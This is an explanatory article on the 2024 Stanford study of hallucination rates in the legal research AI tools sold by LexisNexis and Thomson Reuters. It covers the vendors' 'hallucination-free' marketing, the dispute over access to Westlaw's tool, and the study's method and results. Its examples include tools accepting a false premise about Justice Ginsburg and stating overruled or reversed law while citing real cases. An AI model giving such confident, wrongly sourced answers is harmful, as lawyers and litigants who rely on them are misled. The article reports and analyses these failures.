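# The Dispute Between Stanford RegLab and Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis over Hallucinations in Legal Research AI

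## What the companies promised and what "hallucination-free" meant

In May 2024 six researchers, most of them at Stanford University, released a paper about the AI legal research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to lawyers. Both companies had advertised their tools as largely or wholly free of "hallucination", the tendency of language models to produce false statements that sound right. The researchers reported that the tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers to more than one in six test questions. Thomson Reuters objected that they had tested the wrong product. The researchers replied that the company had refused them access to the right one. Once it granted access, they tested that product too and reissued the paper, about a week after the first release. Much of the dispute is about who tested what and when, but the more basic disagreement is about what the companies had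 promised, because the two sides used "hallucination" to mean different things.

### The parties and their products

Varun Magesh and Faiz Surani, the paper's joint first authors, worked at Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), as did Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor. Their co-authors were Mirac Suzgun and Christopher Manning, both computer scientists at Stanford, and Matthew Dahl of Yale. *Hallucination-Free?*, as published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in April 2025, describes Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, and LexisNexis, part of the RELX group, as having long enjoyed a "virtual duopoly" over legal research in the United States.

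LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI in October 2023. A lawyer types a question in ordinary English, and the tool writes an answer from the company's whole collection of cases, codes, court rules, agency decisions, treatises and practical guidance. Thomson Reuters followed a month later with Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, which works the same way with Westlaw's cases, statutes and regulations, and with the summaries and warning flags that Westlaw's editors attach to them. In January 2024 Thomson Reuters added Ask Practical Law AI, which looks much the same to the user but answers only from Practical Law, a library of some 90,000 guides, templates and other resources that the company's own lawyers maintain. It does not search primary law, meaning cases, statutes and regulations, which is why Thomson Reuters later called it the wrong product to test.

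### Why retrieval looked like a cure

All three tools use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which has two steps. In the first, retrieval, a search system selects a few documents from the database that seem relevant to the question. It may match keywords or compare numerical representations of meaning, which can find relevant passages even when they use different words from the question. In the second, generation, the system puts the text of those documents in the language model's prompt with the question, and the model uses both to write its answer.

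Magesh and colleagues describe this as the difference between a closed-book and an open-book setting. If a language model on its own is asked what year the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, it can rely only on what it retained from its training data. It will probably get a famous case right, but for an obscure one it may produce a plausible year that is wrong. A RAG system first looks up the case and gives the model the record.

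This appealed to lawyers in 2023, when a New York lawyer had just faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Similar incidents followed. Four of the same researchers had earlier found that general-purpose models hallucinated on between 58% and 82% of legal questions. If a model invents cases because it is working from memory, giving it real cases should prevent most of the inventions. This argument is fairly good as far as invented cases are concerned.

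The argument for RAG is weaker when it comes to wrong answers. Some legal questions have no single document that settles them, because the rule developed over many decisions or no court has addressed the point. Similar wording is also a poor guide to whether a case applies, since the closest match may come from another state or predate a change in the law. Where a special rule departs from a general one, the model may follow the general rule it saw often in training instead of the document in its prompt. Even with the right documents, the model still has to combine holdings and rules from texts that specialists wrote for each other, and RAG does little to ensure that it does this correctly.

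### The marketing, 2023 to 2024

Casetext, a start-up that Thomson Reuters did not yet own, made the most sweeping promise. In March 2023 it launched CoCounsel, a legal assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. In an article from that year, *AI and machine learning experts, experienced attorneys*, the company said its engineers had instructed the system to base its answers on actual passages from a legal database or not to answer at all, "leaving no opportunity for CoCounsel to hallucinate". The same article described a process for catching "potential inaccuracies" before users saw them. The two statements are compatible only if "hallucination" has a narrower meaning than "inaccuracy". Casetext did seem to use the word that way, since it wrote of GPT-4 giving incorrect answers and even fabricating information, and used "hallucinates" for the fabrication. A lawyer skimming the article could easily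 miss the distinction. Thomson Reuters bought Casetext in August 2023 for $650 million, the ABA Journal reported.

In the headline of its October 2023 launch release, LexisNexis announced a product "with Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations". "Hallucination-free" described only the linked citations. Further down, the company promised only that Lexis+ AI "minimizes the risk of invented content, or hallucinations". Bob Ambrogi, a lawyer and journalist who runs the legal technology site LawSites, missed this distinction when he praised the product for what it did not do, "such as hallucinate or expose your data". Neither he nor the rest of the press had been able to try it before launch. Such language was common in the trade by then. vLex, a competitor, promised "no hallucinations" from its own assistant, according to the ABA Journal.

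Thomson Reuters used "hallucination" in more than one sense. In its launch release of 15 November 2023, the company described RAG as a way to stop models "making up things like case names and citations", which is the narrow sense of fabrication (Thomson Reuters, 2023). But in *Introducing AI-Assisted Research*, a Thomson Reuters article that Magesh and colleagues date to December 2023, Erik Lindberg, a senior director of Westlaw product management, defined hallucinations as responses that "sound plausible but are completely false". That definition would cover a false statement of law as readily as an invented case. He added, "We avoid that by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". Magesh and colleagues print this as "We avoid [hallucinations]", a fair substitution given his previous sentence. The article did warn lawyers not to rely on an answer without reading the documents behind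 it.

Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, made the claim that sounds most like a measurement. On Ambrogi's podcast in February 2024, he said that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". LawSites later printed the surrounding passage. In it, Dahn first said that when the company puts legal questions to GPT-4 or a similar model alone, the model makes up cases, statutes, citations and the elements of a cause of action (the things a plaintiff has to prove). After explaining RAG and making the "nearly zero" claim, he added that the company did not often see "a made-up case name or a made-up statute". In context, the claim is mostly about invented authorities. That reading is open to doubt, because the elements of a cause of action are legal rules, which a tool can misstate while citing a real case. Dahn was also speaking of the Westlaw tool, which the researchers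 had not tested when they first quoted him.

LexisNexis tried to explain its promise in a blog post on 3 May 2024, three weeks before the paper came out. Wellen, a vice president of product management at the company, wrote that "our promise is not perfection" and that no generative AI tool could deliver complete accuracy. She wrote that Lexis+ AI did deliver "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and that users should check any citation without a link themselves.

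The companies published no test results to support these claims, as Magesh and colleagues emphasize. Without results or a definition of "hallucination-free," buyers could not tell which errors the companies claimed to have removed.

### The study's definition

The researchers scored each answer for correctness, meaning that it is factually right and relevant to the question. They scored only the correct answers for groundedness, meaning that the sources cited for an answer's key propositions are valid and support them. They used these scores to class answers as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated. The question in their worked example is whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. In 2015 the Supreme Court decided in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that it does. The wrong citation in the example is *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning.

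| Hypothetical answer | Correctness | Groundedness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona* | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No, there is no such right | Incorrect | Not scored | Hallucinated |
| The tool declines to answer | Refusal | Not scored | Incomplete |

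A hallucination is any answer that is incorrect or misgrounded. A correct but uncited answer does not count as one, though it leaves the lawyer without the authority she needs.

An accurate answer counts as correct even if it leaves part of the question unanswered, but one false statement makes the whole answer incorrect. The standard for "grounded" is also stricter than the usual one in computer science, where an answer is grounded if it follows the documents the model received. If the search step returns a case from the wrong jurisdiction and the model reports it faithfully, a computer scientist might call the answer grounded. Magesh and colleagues call it misgrounded because they judge the search and the writing together, as a lawyer would have to. They concede that this can be harsh, since they score an answer that cites an overruled case as misgrounded even though the case may still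 give an attorney a useful place to start.

### How a real citation can support a false answer

The gap between this definition and the companies' is clearest in Lexis+ AI's answer when the researchers asked for some notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a January 2010 decision of the federal district court for the Eastern District of Virginia. The case and citation are real, but Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion, and the tool's own summary suggested that a third judge, Ellis, had written it. The opinion wasn't notable either. The court never published it, and only one later decision outside the case's own history cites it. The researchers suspect that the search step matched on superficial similarities, since the plaintiff's name was William Luther and the short order uses the word "judge" nine times.

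This is clearly a hallucination by the study's standard but not by the narrow one, because the tool didn't invent a case. Magesh and colleagues point out that even a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would be hallucination-free by the narrow standard.

The Wilgarten question asked about an imaginary judge, but another of the paper's examples used a more realistic question. Asked about the standard of review in abortion cases, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in 2022. It linked to a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which described *Casey* and had not been overturned. The citation carried a favorable symbol from Shepard's, the LexisNexis service that tracks whether later courts have overruled a decision. The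 answer would have passed every check the company advertised, even though the law was two years out of date. The researchers argue that errors like this one are potentially more dangerous than outright inventions. A lawyer can expose an invented case by searching for it, but finding this kind of error requires reading the source and comparing it with what the tool wrote.

LexisNexis did not really contest the distinction. Jeffrey Pfeifer, its chief product officer for legal products, told LawSites that the authors had "taken a wider position on what constitutes a hallucination", and he praised their framework. He explained that "linked" meant the user could follow a hyperlink to the source, and that a missing link meant the company could not validate the citation. The study's definition is broader than some people use, as LawSites also noted, and many of the hallucinations it counted are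 what a lawyer would ordinarily call getting the law wrong.

A high rate of hallucination in the study's sense therefore does not show that Lexis+ AI linked to cases that do not exist, or that Dahn was wrong about made-up case names. The researchers mention a 2024 social media post reporting that Lexis+ AI had cited cases "decided" in 2025, which would break even the narrow promise, but they do not say whether those citations carried links. The study bears more directly on Lindberg's statement, because he defined hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and said that Westlaw avoided them, and false answers are one of the two kinds of hallucination the study counted.

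Magesh and colleagues also warn that companies that advertise tools as eliminating or avoiding hallucinations, without specifying which mistakes they mean, may face civil claims for unfair competition or for false or unsubstantiated advertising. They cite section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets businesses sue competitors over misleading advertisements. They also note that the Securities and Exchange Commission had charged two investment advisers with making misleading claims about their use of AI, and that the Federal Trade Commission had warned businesses about AI claims that lack scientific support. They do not accuse either company of breaking the law.

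### How the wording changed

LexisNexis has since changed some of its language, and stored copies of its web pages show part of the change. The April 2025 copy of Wellen's post opens by noting that the launch phrase about hallucination-free citations had "raised some eyebrows", and it contains the "100% hallucination-free" promise. A January 2026 copy still bears the date 3 May 2024, but the opening paragraph is gone and the post now promises that linked citations are "verified and reliable". The title in this copy is *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations* (Wellen, 2024), while the Stanford paper's reference list has "Hallucination-Free" in place of "Trustworthy".

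The company went further on its British site. A February 2026 copy of Wellen's *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Linked Legal Citations* quotes the launch slogan as "with linked legal citations" and promises only that all results have them. The page's web address still contains "hallucination-free".

On 1 June 2024, LexisNexis advertised the Stanford results in a post titled *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024). In the copy stored in February 2026, the company describes the launch as having offered "authority-backed linked legal citations". The October 2023 release has "hallucination-free" in place of "authority-backed", and the post still uses "hallucination-free" in two other places. Either the company misquoted its own slogan in June 2024, or somebody later replaced some instances and missed others. Magesh and colleagues cite an April 2024 LexisNexis release for the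 sentence about not promising perfection, but the copy stored in February 2026 has no such sentence. They may have meant Wellen's post, where it does appear.

These copies show that Wellen's post changed at some point between April 2025 and January 2026, but not why. The change may have been a response to the paper, which the journal published in April 2025, but a rebranding or routine legal advice could also explain it.

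By 2026 both companies were selling successor products. LexisNexis renamed Lexis+ AI as Lexis+ with Protégé in February. As of October 2026, the company promised "verified and traceable" results on its product page, *Lexis+ with Protégé*, which did not use the word "hallucination". In May it had added a feature that checks the citations in a draft, whether a lawyer or the AI wrote it, and flags any that it cannot find. According to LawSites' *LexisNexis Expands Lexis+ with Protégé, Adding Agentic Skills, Collaboration Workrooms* (2026), the company says the feature confirms that a cited authority "exists and is retrievable". Ambrogi took this to mean that the feature cannot tell whether the authority supports the point it is cited for. If he is right, the feature would not have flagged *Luther v. Locke*.

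Thomson Reuters launched CoCounsel Legal in August 2025, together with a research agent called Deep Research and a new version of Westlaw (LawSites, *Thomson Reuters Launches CoCounsel Legal with Agentic AI and Deep Research Capabilities*, 2025). The company's recent marketing emphasizes testing. *Beyond the basics*, online in June 2026, describes the product as "tested on real-world legal tasks", and *From capability to confidence*, online in July 2026, mentions the thousands of internal tests that Casetext ran before releasing the original CoCounsel. David Wong, the chief product officer, told an investor's newsletter, FastForward, that the company was working hard to mitigate the risk of hallucination and urged customers always to check their work. This is a more modest claim than Lindberg's "We avoid that", which was still on the Thomson Reuters website in August 2026.

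## The first version and the argument over access

The researchers released the first version of their paper on Thursday 23 May 2024, with an announcement from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). That day, the librarian Gary Price (2024) copied parts of the announcement in *New Findings*, under its original headline, "Legal Models Hallucinate in 1 Out of 6 Queries". In those parts, the researchers wrote that they had tested the claims of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, "the parent company of Westlaw". They had not tested Westlaw's AI research tool. They explained why on page 9 of the 30-page paper, and much of the argument over the following week was about that explanation.

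### What the first version reported

Between 22 March and 22 April 2024, the researchers put just over 200 legal questions to Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and, for comparison, GPT-4 without a legal database. They had preregistered the questions, lodging the list with an outside registry beforehand so that they could not later choose questions based on how badly the tools answered them.

In the abstract, which Stanford Law School still posts, Magesh and colleagues wrote that the two companies' tools "each hallucinate more than 17% of the time". The tools differed much more on the other measures. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI answered 18% accurately according to the text and 19% according to the figure. The researchers also wrote that Ask Practical Law AI refused 62% of the questions. That was probably a little imprecise, since in the journal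 version 62% is the share of incomplete answers, which includes answers without citations as well as refusals.

The comparison least favorable to Thomson Reuters excluded refusals. Among the questions it answered, Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as GPT-4 and more than twice as often as Lexis+ AI. Out of every 100 questions, Ask Practical Law AI gave about 38 full answers, and about half of those were false or wrongly sourced. Lexis+ AI gave about 82, and roughly one in five of those had the same problems.

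### The wrong product?

One of the test questions asked who wrote the opinion in a 1994 decision of the federal court in Massachusetts. Practical Law, the only source Ask Practical Law AI draws on, is unlikely to contain that fact. If the search finds nothing useful, the tool should decline to answer, and Emily Colbert, the Thomson Reuters executive in charge of Practical Law, wrote in a company blog post that Thomson Reuters had designed it to do this. The researchers knew that Practical Law's coverage was limited. They wrote in the first version that its documents "cover a small fraction of legal topics", a passage quoted in Artificial Lawyer's *Problematic Stanford GenAI Study Takes Aim at Thomson Reuters + LexisNexis*.

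The 62% figure therefore mostly measures how badly the questions fitted the library. Thomson Reuters made this objection in a statement on 24 May. It said that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for research on primary law and that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was "the right tool for this work". Greg Lambert, the chief knowledge services officer at the law firm Jackson Walker, had already made the same point on LinkedIn, asking the researchers to use the "ACTUAL LEGAL RESEARCH TOOL WESTLAW".

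This is a valid objection to ranking the two companies. The researchers compared the products directly, writing that Lexis+ AI gave accurate responses "at more than three times the rate" of Ask Practical Law AI. On 1 June, two days after the researchers had published figures for the Westlaw tool, LexisNexis put "More Than Three Times" in the title of its post about the study. Later in the post, the company conceded that the two firms' different product strategies had limited any "true head-to-head comparison".

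The objection explains much less about the hallucinations. Ask Practical Law AI was built to decline questions outside its library, but it still gave false or wrongly sourced answers to nearly a fifth of the questions, including some whose right answers were in the library. In one example from Magesh and colleagues, the tool wrote that a person under a domestic violence restraining order could be barred from buying a gun in the Fifth Circuit, one of the regional federal appeals courts. The Practical Law article it cited said the Fifth Circuit had held the federal ban on possession unconstitutional. In another case, the tool presented the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current and cited three Practical Law articles. All three discussed the end of that test, and one had "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. The tool could have answered both questions correctly without access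 to Westlaw's cases.

The researchers also had some grounds for treating Ask Practical Law AI as a research product. Thomson Reuters advertised Practical Law as helping attorneys "deliver accurate answers quickly and confidently" across all major practice areas. Practical Law's home page was titled "Practical Law US—Westlaw", and law schools including Yale and Berkeley described the AI tool as part of Westlaw. These are good reasons to test the tool, but not to compare its accuracy with that of Lexis+ AI, which could search all of LexisNexis's case law.

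### Who asked for access, and when

The researchers answered on page 9 that the Westlaw tool was "not yet generally available" and that the company had denied "multiple requests" for access during their evaluation. Ho told LawSites by email that there had been three requests, and the journal version gives the same number. Ho wrote that "we were not granted access", which could also mean that the requests went unanswered, while the journal version says "denied". Thomson Reuters did not mention the requests in its 24 May statement or in Colbert's post. It said that it had "now" made the tool available, which Artificial Lawyer's *The GenAI TR/Lexis Study* took as confirmation that the researchers had lacked access before.

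Thomson Reuters does not seem to have singled Stanford out. Lambert wrote in 3 Geeks and Law Blog's *Reflections on the Stanford HAI Report on Legal AI Research Tools* that the company had not released the tool to any academic institution, and he complained that the researchers had made the refusal sound "nefarious". LexisNexis, a competitor with good reason to mention it, also said that law schools did not have the tool. Magesh and colleagues agree in the journal version that when they ran their first tests, only law firms could get it. "Not yet generally available" was a fair description, but it could suggest that the product had not launched, when Thomson Reuters had been selling it to firms since November.

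A general policy is a better explanation than a grudge, but it does not answer Ho's wider complaint that "transparency and benchmarking is sorely lacking in this space". If a company sells a research tool to law firms but keeps it from universities, academics cannot check its advertising, whatever the reason for the policy.

The two sides' accounts are harder to reconcile on when Thomson Reuters stopped refusing access. Colbert wrote that the researchers offered the company a "pre-read" of the paper in the days before publication, and that the company then pointed them to the Westlaw tool "and provided access to the product". Magesh and colleagues say they got access after the first version came out.

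| Date in 2024 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March to 22 April | The researchers test the other tools, without access to Westlaw's | Magesh and colleagues |
| "In the days before" publication | Thomson Reuters sees the paper and provides access | Thomson Reuters (Colbert) |
| 23 May | Stanford announces the first version | Price |
| 23 May | The researchers start running questions on the Westlaw tool | Magesh and colleagues |
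| After the first release | Thomson Reuters provides access | Magesh and colleagues |
| 24 May | Thomson Reuters says it has "now" made the tool available | Price |
| 27 May | The researchers finish running questions on the Westlaw tool | Magesh and colleagues |

The researchers say they started work on the Westlaw tool on 23 May, the day the paper came out, so if access did follow the release, it followed within hours. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) supports the researchers' order of events, reporting that Thomson Reuters agreed to give access "shortly after the report came out".

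A footnote in the first version supports part of Colbert's account. The researchers wrote that they had clarified how Westlaw and Practical Law relate "upon request by Westlaw and Thomson Reuters representatives", who regarded them as separate product lines. The two sides were therefore in touch before publication, and the company had already objected to blurring the distinction between its products. Neither the footnote nor the sentence on page 9 establishes when the researchers got access. On page 9 they wrote only that the company had denied access "at the time we conducted the evaluation", which would be true on either account. Thomson Reuters may have offered access before the release, with the researchers able to log in only afterwards, but that is a guess, and neither side seems to have published the emails that would test it.

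The order of events affects how to judge the decision to publish. If Colbert is right, the researchers released a comparison they knew the company disputed when they had, or nearly had, the proper tool, and waiting a week would have fixed the problem. If the journal version is right, the company had already refused them three times, and they had no strong reason to expect a different answer. Artificial Lawyer asked whether they could have waited, though it also had "a lot of sympathy for wanting to press ahead". On both accounts, Thomson Reuters withheld the tool throughout March and April, while they were testing.

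### Lambert's charge

Lambert went further in his blog post, which he wrote after the revised version appeared. Under the heading "Stanford and Unclean Hands", he wrote that the team appeared to him to have released the first version to pressure Thomson Reuters into giving it access, and he said this "did work".

Lambert's only evidence that the researchers published to force the company to grant access was the order of events, which the two sides dispute. His charge fits the researchers' account, in which the paper came out before they got access. In Colbert's account, the company had already provided access, so the release could not have forced it to, although the prospect of a release might have. Ho did use the company's refusal as an argument, telling LawSites that it "illustrates a core point of the study", but that does not show that the researchers published to end the refusal.

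Lambert's complaint about page 9 is stronger. He thought the disclosure belonged "up front and center", and the abstract would have been the natural place. Anyone who read only the abstract would have learned that Thomson Reuters's tools hallucinated more than 17% of the time, but not that the study had not tested the company's main research tool.

In Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, he said that vendors had "over-promised" on hallucinations and that the paper, despite its shortcomings, was "pulling on a thread of truth". He also favored independent testing, but he later told Steven Lerner, a columnist at Law360 Pulse, that the episode "may have put a stain on academics" who do this kind of research.

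### Justice Ginsburg and the "nearly zero" quotation

Much of the early criticism centered on one example. The researchers had asked Ask Practical Law AI, "Why did Justice Ginsburg dissent in Obergefell?" She had actually joined the majority for same-sex marriage. The tool accepted the false premise and, according to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), attributed the supposed dissent to her views on international copyright.

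Lambert asked the Westlaw tool the same question, and it correctly answered that Ginsburg had not dissented. LawSites called the example a "dramatic illustration" of why the choice of product mattered. The example is some evidence for that, but it is only one question, and these tools can answer the same question differently each time.

The example was also unrepresentative of the study's results and of how the tool usually failed. The researchers had tried the Ginsburg question before they drew up their list of questions, so it did not count toward any of the percentages. Ask Practical Law AI seldom hallucinated on the study's false-premise questions, because it declined to answer the great majority of them.

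Artificial Lawyer asked whether "deliberately misleading questions" were a sound way to test a tool for lawyers, who generally know roughly what they are looking for. The concern is reasonable, but such questions do not explain the headline rates. Only 22 of the 202 questions had a false premise, and the tools were most accurate on those, so dropping them would probably have made the tools look slightly worse.

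The critics were right that the researchers misapplied Dahn's "nearly zero" remark. It was about Westlaw's tool, but on page 9 the researchers attached it to their description of Ask Practical Law AI. LawSites pointed out that they quoted it twice without acknowledging the difference. In the journal version, they correctly place the claim "within Westlaw AI-Assisted Research". The mistake did not affect any of the measurements, but it made Thomson Reuters appear to have promised near-perfection for Ask Practical Law AI.

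### LexisNexis's complaint

LexisNexis could not object to the researchers' choice of product, but Pfeifer said that Ho had not contacted the company and that its own analysis suggested "a much lower rate of hallucination". Stanford's spokespeople did not address LexisNexis in their reply to Artificial Lawyer.

The researchers may not have needed to ask LexisNexis for access, because it had opened Lexis+ AI to all law faculty and students in February 2024, a month before the tests began. Researchers do not owe a company advance notice that they are testing a product already on the market, and notice would let the company prepare. Still, if Thomson Reuters got to read the paper early and LexisNexis did not, the difference is hard to justify.

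An early look would have let LexisNexis raise one substantive point, that the study had not tested the latest version of Lexis+ AI. The company released that version in late April, after the researchers had finished testing, and Pfeifer said it would "address many of the issues noted". The researchers had disclosed the new version in a footnote and cautioned that their results did not cover it. Artificial Lawyer thought they might have emphasized this more, but accepted that a reviewer who always waits for the next version will never publish. Because of the update, 17% may not be the error rate of Lexis+ AI in June 2024, but the finding still stands for the version lawyers were using in March and April.

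### How the press told the story

Readers got quite different accounts from different sources. Legal Dive led with the 17% figure and the risk that checking every answer would cancel out the time saved. It attributed the Ginsburg answer to "one of the tools" without saying which, then printed a long response from LexisNexis and none from Thomson Reuters. The article did not mention the dispute over the wrong product, and a reader could easily have concluded that the Ginsburg answer came from Lexis+ AI.

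Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* quoted LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters and, in an update, the researchers. It reported that LexisNexis's accuracy was three times that of Thomson Reuters, but only the Thomson Reuters spokesperson explained why that comparison was unfair. A note at the end of the article disclosed that LexisNexis owns Law360, though the headline did not favor LexisNexis over Thomson Reuters.

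Thomson Reuters owns the news agency Reuters, which does not appear to have covered the study. It is difficult to prove that no story ran, and the lack of one would not show that Thomson Reuters had interfered. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, did report the findings, and Free Malaysia Today carried its account on 9 June as *AI legal research tools unreliable, prone to ‘hallucinations’, finds new study* (2024). The article came out after the revised version of the study and gave that version's error range of 17% to 33%, but it did not mention the argument over access.

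The trade press was more critical of the researchers. Artificial Lawyer called the study "problematic" and then a "debacle", though by 25 May it described the episode as unfortunate for both Stanford and Thomson Reuters. It suggested that the 19% accuracy figure should have been a warning sign, because a company of Thomson Reuters' size was unlikely to release such a weak product, and it assumed that the Westlaw tool would have done better. Colbert was just as confident, writing that a follow-up study would be positive "because that's what we hear from our customers every day".

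Ambrogi published the fullest account of both sides on LawSites the following week, under the heading "Apples to Oranges". He thought the comparison was "by no means" fair, and he printed long statements from both companies as well as Ho's reply. Ho confirmed that the team would add the Westlaw tool to its results but could not say when, because grading the answers took so much work. The revised version came out on 30 May.

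## How Westlaw was tested and what the revised version found

Thomson Reuters had called Westlaw AI-Assisted Research the right tool for legal research, so the researchers gave it the same 202 questions they had given the other tools. It gave about twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI had, but also about twice as many false or wrongly sourced ones.

### The questions

Magesh and colleagues registered their questions on 22 March 2024, two months before they could use the Westlaw tool. They took 20 from a bar exam course and 20 from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tests for AI, and wrote or adapted the other 162.

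Eighty questions covered general research. Some came from practice bar exams, some asked for a settled rule (such as the four factors in copyright's fair use test), and some asked how one Supreme Court decision had treated another. Seventy asked about law that varies by place or time, such as disagreements among the regional federal appeals courts, recent changes in the law, and courts' local rules. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as the year of a decision or the judge who wrote it.

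The last 22 questions had false premises, some plausible and some absurd. One asked for a case holding that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels. The right response was to say that no such case exists. The researchers also gave credit to a tool that said it could find nothing, but only on these questions.

The researchers reworded 15 questions after registering them, mostly to clarify that the questions were about federal courts. Without those 15, Westlaw's hallucination rate falls from 33% to 31% and Lexis+ AI's from 17% to 16%, so the edits don't explain the results. The researchers had also tried one question, about the "undue burden" test, before registering it.

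### Running the questions and grading the answers

The researchers pasted each question by hand into the tool's chat window and started a new conversation each time so that earlier questions could not affect the answer. They ran the Westlaw questions over five days in late May, about a month after they finished testing the other tools.

The researchers gave GPT-4 each question with an instruction to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, but gave the legal tools only the question. They wanted GPT-4's answers to resemble those of the legal tools, though telling a model not to hedge may also encourage it to guess.

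Three people shared the first round of grading. They checked the answers against answer keys, court websites, case records and legal news articles, and relied on their own legal knowledge for questions about well-known doctrines. A false statement counted against an answer even if it was irrelevant to the question. On the ten questions that asked for a formatted citation, leaving out the court could by itself count against an answer.

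A fourth person then regraded a random sample of 48 answers, using only the written instructions and without seeing the first grades. The two sets of grades matched on 41 of the 48, or 85.4%. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck, since there were only three possible outcomes. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

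A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The researchers reported 0.77, which is a good score for legal judgments of this kind, but the graders still disagreed on about one answer in seven. The score implies that they would have agreed on about 37% of the answers by chance.

The Westlaw grading has two further weaknesses. The researchers did it quickly, publishing three days after they ran the last question. They also don't describe any attempt to hide from the graders which tool wrote each answer, and they were publicly arguing with one of the companies at the time. Hiding it would have been difficult because the citations often reveal the tool. The researchers did recheck every answer they had graded as a hallucination, for all the tools, and the results changed very little. For example, the accuracy of Ask Practical Law AI went from 19% to 20%.

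### The results

The percentages below come from the counts in the journal version. The approximate 95% margins show how much each figure might vary by chance with a different set of 202 similar questions.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% (±7) | 18% (±5) | 17% (±5) |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% (±7) | 25% (±6) | 33% (±6) |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% (±5) | 63% (±7) | 17% (±5) |
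| GPT-4, without a legal database | 49% (±7) | 8% (±4) | 43% (±7) |

The researchers were a little careless with the figures for Westlaw. They give its accuracy as 42% in one passage and 41% in another, and the Stanford HAI summary gives its hallucination rate as "more than 34%". They counted 85 accurate answers and 66 hallucinated ones, or 42% and just under 33%.

Thomson Reuters was right that Ask Practical Law AI gave a poor idea of what its research tool could do. Westlaw gave 77 more complete answers, of which 45 were accurate and 32 were hallucinated. LexisNexis had advertised that its tool was more than three times as accurate as its rival's, but it was only about one and a half times as accurate as Westlaw. Thomson Reuters had also implied that testing the proper tool would make the company look better, but Westlaw hallucinated more than Ask Practical Law AI, so Colbert's prediction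 of a positive follow-up was at best half right.

Chance probably does not explain the gap between the hallucination rates of Westlaw and Lexis+ AI, which is about 16 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 8. Grading errors probably do not explain it either. If the graders had disagreed about one in seven of Westlaw's answers, about 29 grades would have been in dispute, and the gap is equivalent to 32 answers. Nearly every disputed grade would have had to go wrongly against Westlaw.

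The researchers believed that Thomson Reuters had built the Westlaw tool on GPT-4, yet GPT-4 on its own gave 98 accurate answers to Westlaw's 85, though a difference that small could be chance. Westlaw hallucinated less often overall, but much of that advantage came from giving fewer full answers. Among full answers, the rates were close, at 44% for Westlaw and 47% for GPT-4. Lexis+ AI hallucinated in only 21% of its full answers, which is much better evidence that retrieval can help.

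### Two errors in detail

One of Westlaw's errors concerned a mortgage fraud case. A 1996 federal law requires people convicted of property crimes to repay what the victim lost, minus the value of "any part of the property" the victim has gotten back. Benjamin Robers had helped obtain loans by fraud, and the lenders later took the houses that secured the loans. The courts had to decide whether a lender gets part of its property back when it takes the house or only when it sells the house.

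In *Robers v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a lender who receives a house as collateral gets back part of the loan money only when the house is sold, because the lender lost money, not a house. The vote was 9–0, according to SCOTUSblog, a site that follows the court. Westlaw gave the researchers the opposite answer, that when the lender receives the collateral, "this is considered a return of 'any part' of the loan money", and cited *Robers* as the case that established this.

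The mistake could change how much an offender owes. Suppose a bank lends $200,000, takes a house worth $150,000 and sells it for $100,000 after prices fall. The offender still owes $100,000 under *Robers*, but would owe $50,000 under Westlaw's version. The case is real and is the right one to cite, so a lawyer would have to read the opinion to find the mistake.

The other error should have been easier to spot. In *Millbrook v. United States* (2013), the Supreme Court held that people can sue the federal government over deliberate wrongs by its law enforcement officers even if the officer was not carrying out a search, a seizure or an arrest at the time. Westlaw wrote that *Millbrook* "was reversed by the same case at a later date", referring to *Davis v. State*, a 2017 decision of the Nebraska Supreme Court.

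A state court cannot reverse the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law. Magesh and colleagues also point out that the Nebraska court had not cited *Millbrook*. Most American lawyers would notice that something was wrong, but a person without a lawyer might abandon a good claim. Ask Practical Law AI also got this rule wrong. It said people could sue only if the officer was searching, seizing evidence or making an arrest, but the article it cited relied on *Millbrook* to say the opposite.

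Most of the published Westlaw errors are misreadings of real sources, but at least one comes close to fabrication in the companies' narrow sense. Westlaw described a nonexistent paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules. The rule it named is real, so this is not quite the "made-up statute" that Dahn said the company did not often see. The researchers do not report how many of the 66 hallucinations were of this kind, so his claim can't be tested directly against their figures.

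They also noticed that Westlaw repeatedly stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the system wrote its answer first and added citations afterwards, leaving out any case that Westlaw's editors had marked as bad law. This is only a guess about a closed system, but if it is right, a safeguard against bad citations left the bad law in the answer and removed the citation that would have helped readers catch it.

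### Why the tools went wrong

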